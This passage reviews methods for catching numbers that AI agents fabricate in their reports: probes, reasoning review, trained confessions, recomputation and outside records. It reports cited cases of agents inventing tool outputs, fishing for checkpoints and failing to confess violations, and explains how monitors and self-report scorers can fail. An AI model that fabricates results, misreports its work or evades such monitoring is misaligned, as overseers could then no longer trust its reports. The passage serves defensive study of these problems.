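A general-purpose deception probe may be the wrong goal. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and training a probe for it. An auditor would then need a probe trained on numbers that agents invented, and nobody seems to have published one.

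### Probes on agents' reports

No published test seems to have measured how often any internal method catches invented numbers in an agent's own report. The closest, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), mostly covers false claims about actions. Agents did everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps under pressures such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order from a superior. An LLM judge then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. In one run, an agent invented tool outputs and return numbers for an online order, although no return had gone through.

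Zhang and colleagues couldn't access the activations of Gemini, the closed model in this part of the study, so they fed the transcripts of its runs through a smaller open model and trained probes on that model's activations. The test included 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without one.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 2% | 57% |
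| 5% | 100% |

A run has many turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be much higher than these rates, but the AUROC of 0.979 suggests that it was not. If that figure compares whole runs, at most about 5% of honest runs raised an alarm at the 2% setting.

These are good results for a method that takes little compute, but the probe used another model's activations, so it could not show what Gemini internally represented as true. It probably picked up signs in the text, such as a claim of success after an error message. The labels came from comparing the report with the record, as an auditor would, so the probe predicted the result of an audit that was already possible with the same transcript. Its advantage is that it takes less compute than having an LLM judge read every run.

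### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. A reviewer, usually another LLM, reads this text along with the agent's actions and reports any passage that suggests misconduct. One example is Claude Fable 5's note about rerunning training to fish for better checkpoints.

Explicit statements like this one are stronger evidence of intent than any digit or file. Reading a model's reasoning can also help where probes fail. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites work by Ying and colleagues on models trained to deny things they demonstrably know. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on earlier ones, but an LLM that read the reasoning still did well.

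The method depends on the model writing down what matters. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers. When asked to review that claim by itself, the models identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. In the chat, they questioned it in their reasoning in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway. For two subtler kinds of impossible statistic, they raised doubts in their reasoning in about 1% to 6% of cases.

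Probes would not have filled the gap. In the two open models that Pradhan and Goley examined, probes could separate valid from impossible statistics when each claim stood alone, but did little better than chance in the chat. An arithmetic check needs no help from the model's attention. For a share near 75% and 2,400 customers, the interval should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400) = 3.5 percentage points

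wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what changed its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes 1,792 cases in which researchers removed news articles from a forecasting model's input or added distracting ones. Changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the written reasoning (0.215), and more strongly with changes in a probe's score (0.565). In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't, the probe's score moved in the right direction 78.5% of the time.

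Training can make the reasoning less useful. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) connects this to badly designed rewards, which also teach models to exploit loopholes. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. For instance, if an agent chose one of several defensible analyses because it gave a favorable result, the reasoning would be a reviewer's only evidence.

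In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The finding is about oversight of agents in general, but it is a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning alone when checking its numbers.

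### Trained self-reports

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to admit misconduct. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report. The model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate scoring model rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the original answer. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line that rewards people for reporting their own crimes and lets them keep what they stole.

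In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled an 11-word sentence "(12)" and a 19-word sentence "(18)". Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement. Recounting the words would also have caught the errors.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Those cases include ones in which it behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if it broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

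OpenAI found that almost all of the missed violations occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession is therefore unlikely to reveal that an agent copied a baseline's score by accident. Confessions are more promising for detecting results that an agent knowingly made up.

OpenAI also tested confessions in training where a weak scoring model graded both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the scoring model in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting a violation is easier than inventing a convincing denial.

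That may hold only while the scoring model can check the confession. If an agent reports that everything went well and the scoring model can't tell whether an experiment took place, a false report scores as well as a true one. A scoring model with access to the agent's files and the provider's records would be harder to fool, but it would then be auditing the agent.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the self-reporting in a separate set of weights that are switched off while the model does its normal work, so training the self-reports can't change how the model does that work.

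### Four numbers judged both ways

The table gives examples of the difference between a model's doubt and missing evidence. It lists what internal detection and forensic accounting would each probably find, because no study has applied both to the same agent-made numbers.

| Number in the report | Signs inside the model | Audit checks |
|---|---|---|
| An accuracy that the agent made up after its experiment crashed | Often present, and the reasoning or a confession may admit it | Recomputation fails because there are no data |
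| The baseline's score, copied by accident into the new method's row | Weak or absent | Comparing the sentence with the file's labels may reveal it |
| A score that the agent's script drew from a random-number generator | Most likely when the agent wrote the script | The report matches the files, so somebody has to read the code or obtain outside records |
| A correct difference that the model calculated without a program | Possible doubt, which causes a false alarm | Recomputation confirms the number |

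The script's score can mislead internal methods because the program did return 0.847 and the agent copies it correctly in the last step. A probe that scores only the finished sentence may find nothing unusual. A reviewer should start where the download failed and the agent decided what to do next. If the agent has since summarized or deleted that part of its log, the evidence may be gone.

A warning from inside the model isn't enough to tell whether a number is false. In Wang's test, half of Llama's correct answers were uncertain. Deleting every uncertain number would have removed many correct ones that recalculating would have kept.

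An audit alone can't establish that an agent intended to fabricate a number, but if the agent wrote "the run crashed, so I'll use a plausible value" in its reasoning, there is little doubt that it did.

### What each method needs

A company that runs its own model can use every detection method, but a journal editor who receives only a finished paper can't inspect the activations of the agent that wrote it or ask that agent for a confession.

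| Method | Access needed | Closed models | Finished documents | Cost | Weakness under adaptation or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Activations and labeled examples | By the developer, or by running the text through an open model | Through another model | Very low once trained | Training that rewards low probe scores could teach the model to hide the signal |
| Token probability and P(True) | Output probabilities | If the provider shares them | Through another model | At most one more pass through the model | A model can learn to be confident in invented numbers |
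| Semantic entropy | The model and the original question | Yes | No | Several extra answers | Consistent inventions look certain |
| Reasoning review | The written reasoning | If the provider shares it | Only with a saved log | An LLM or a person has to read the log | The model can leave out what matters |
| Trained self-reports | A model trained to give them | If the developer offers them | Only if the session can continue | One extra answer, plus training | A scorer that can't check the report may reward false ones |
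| Tracing and recomputation | Data, code and result files | Yes | Yes, with the files | Often seconds for a program, more for an audit agent | The agent can forge files that it creates |
| Outside records | A bank, archive or computing provider | Yes | Yes | Requests and staff time | Hard to forge, but they cover few numbers |

A checker can run a finished document through a different model from the one that wrote it and probe the second model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked almost as well on other models' text, with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Such a probe can find a doubtful date in any document, but its result depends on the second model's activations as it reads the text and doesn't show the first model's internal state when it wrote it.

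A probe takes little compute to run, but training it requires labelled examples. In Wang's test, the probe added one multiplication of two lists of numbers per answer, while generating eight repeated answers took eight times as much compute as the original. For Obeso and colleagues, labelling meant using the web to check the names and dates in thousands of long answers. A probe for invented results would need agent reports in which an auditor had already established which numbers were false.

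Audit checks have a practical advantage in a dispute over a probe score of, say, 0.93, which gives the author nothing to check or correct. A checker can show the author that the data give 81.8% where the paper reports 84.8%, and the author can repeat the calculation.

### Combining warnings

If a probe and an audit check both flag the same number, how much more likely is it to be false? Suppose 100 of 2,500 numbers (4%) are false, and each method flags 60% of the false numbers and 10% of the correct ones.

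One check flags 60 false numbers and 240 correct ones, so 20% of its flags are right. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, both flag 36 false numbers (60% of the 60) and 24 correct ones (10% of the 240), so 60% of the numbers that both checks flag are false.

The same result follows from the odds. At first there is one false number for every 24 correct ones. Each warning is six times as likely for a false number as for a correct one, so two independent warnings raise the odds to

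1/24 × 6 × 6 = 1.5,

or three false numbers for every two correct ones.

Now suppose the checks are correlated. A sentence with many results might raise the model's uncertainty and also cause errors in a tracing program, whether or not the numbers are right. Say the second check also flags 80% of the false numbers that the first flagged, and 50% of the correct ones.

| Numbers flagged by | False | Correct | Share of flags that are right |
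|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Both, independent | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Both, correlated | 48 | 120 | 29% |

Each check alone is as accurate as before, but the second warning now multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If the second check always flagged the same numbers as the first, it would add no information.

Warning signals from inside the same model seem to overlap. When Wang combined the probe with token probabilities and P(True), the AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the main set of questions and fell slightly for one model on the smaller set. The forecasting study is more encouraging because its probe picked up changes that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

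A probe and a recomputation should fail on the same numbers less often than two internal measures would, because the probe depends on the model's state and the recomputation depends on the data. That would make them a better pair, but this is a guess until somebody measures it.

For now, internal warnings are most useful for deciding what to audit first. In Wang's test, reviewing the most suspicious 20% of Qwen's answers would have missed 55% of the errors, and about one in five of the unreviewed answers would still have been wrong. A checker should recompute the flagged numbers first, then a random sample of the rest, because the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that a number is right.

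Internal methods and audit checks have no common benchmark. Probes' catch rates come from tests on names, financial questions and false claims about actions, so they aren't directly comparable with recomputation's rate of 14 out of 16 errors caught. The papers that Lee and colleagues released could provide a common benchmark, since some of the agents run on open-weight models. Where transcripts exist, researchers could run them through the same models, record the activations, and compare the resulting warnings with the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled by hand.
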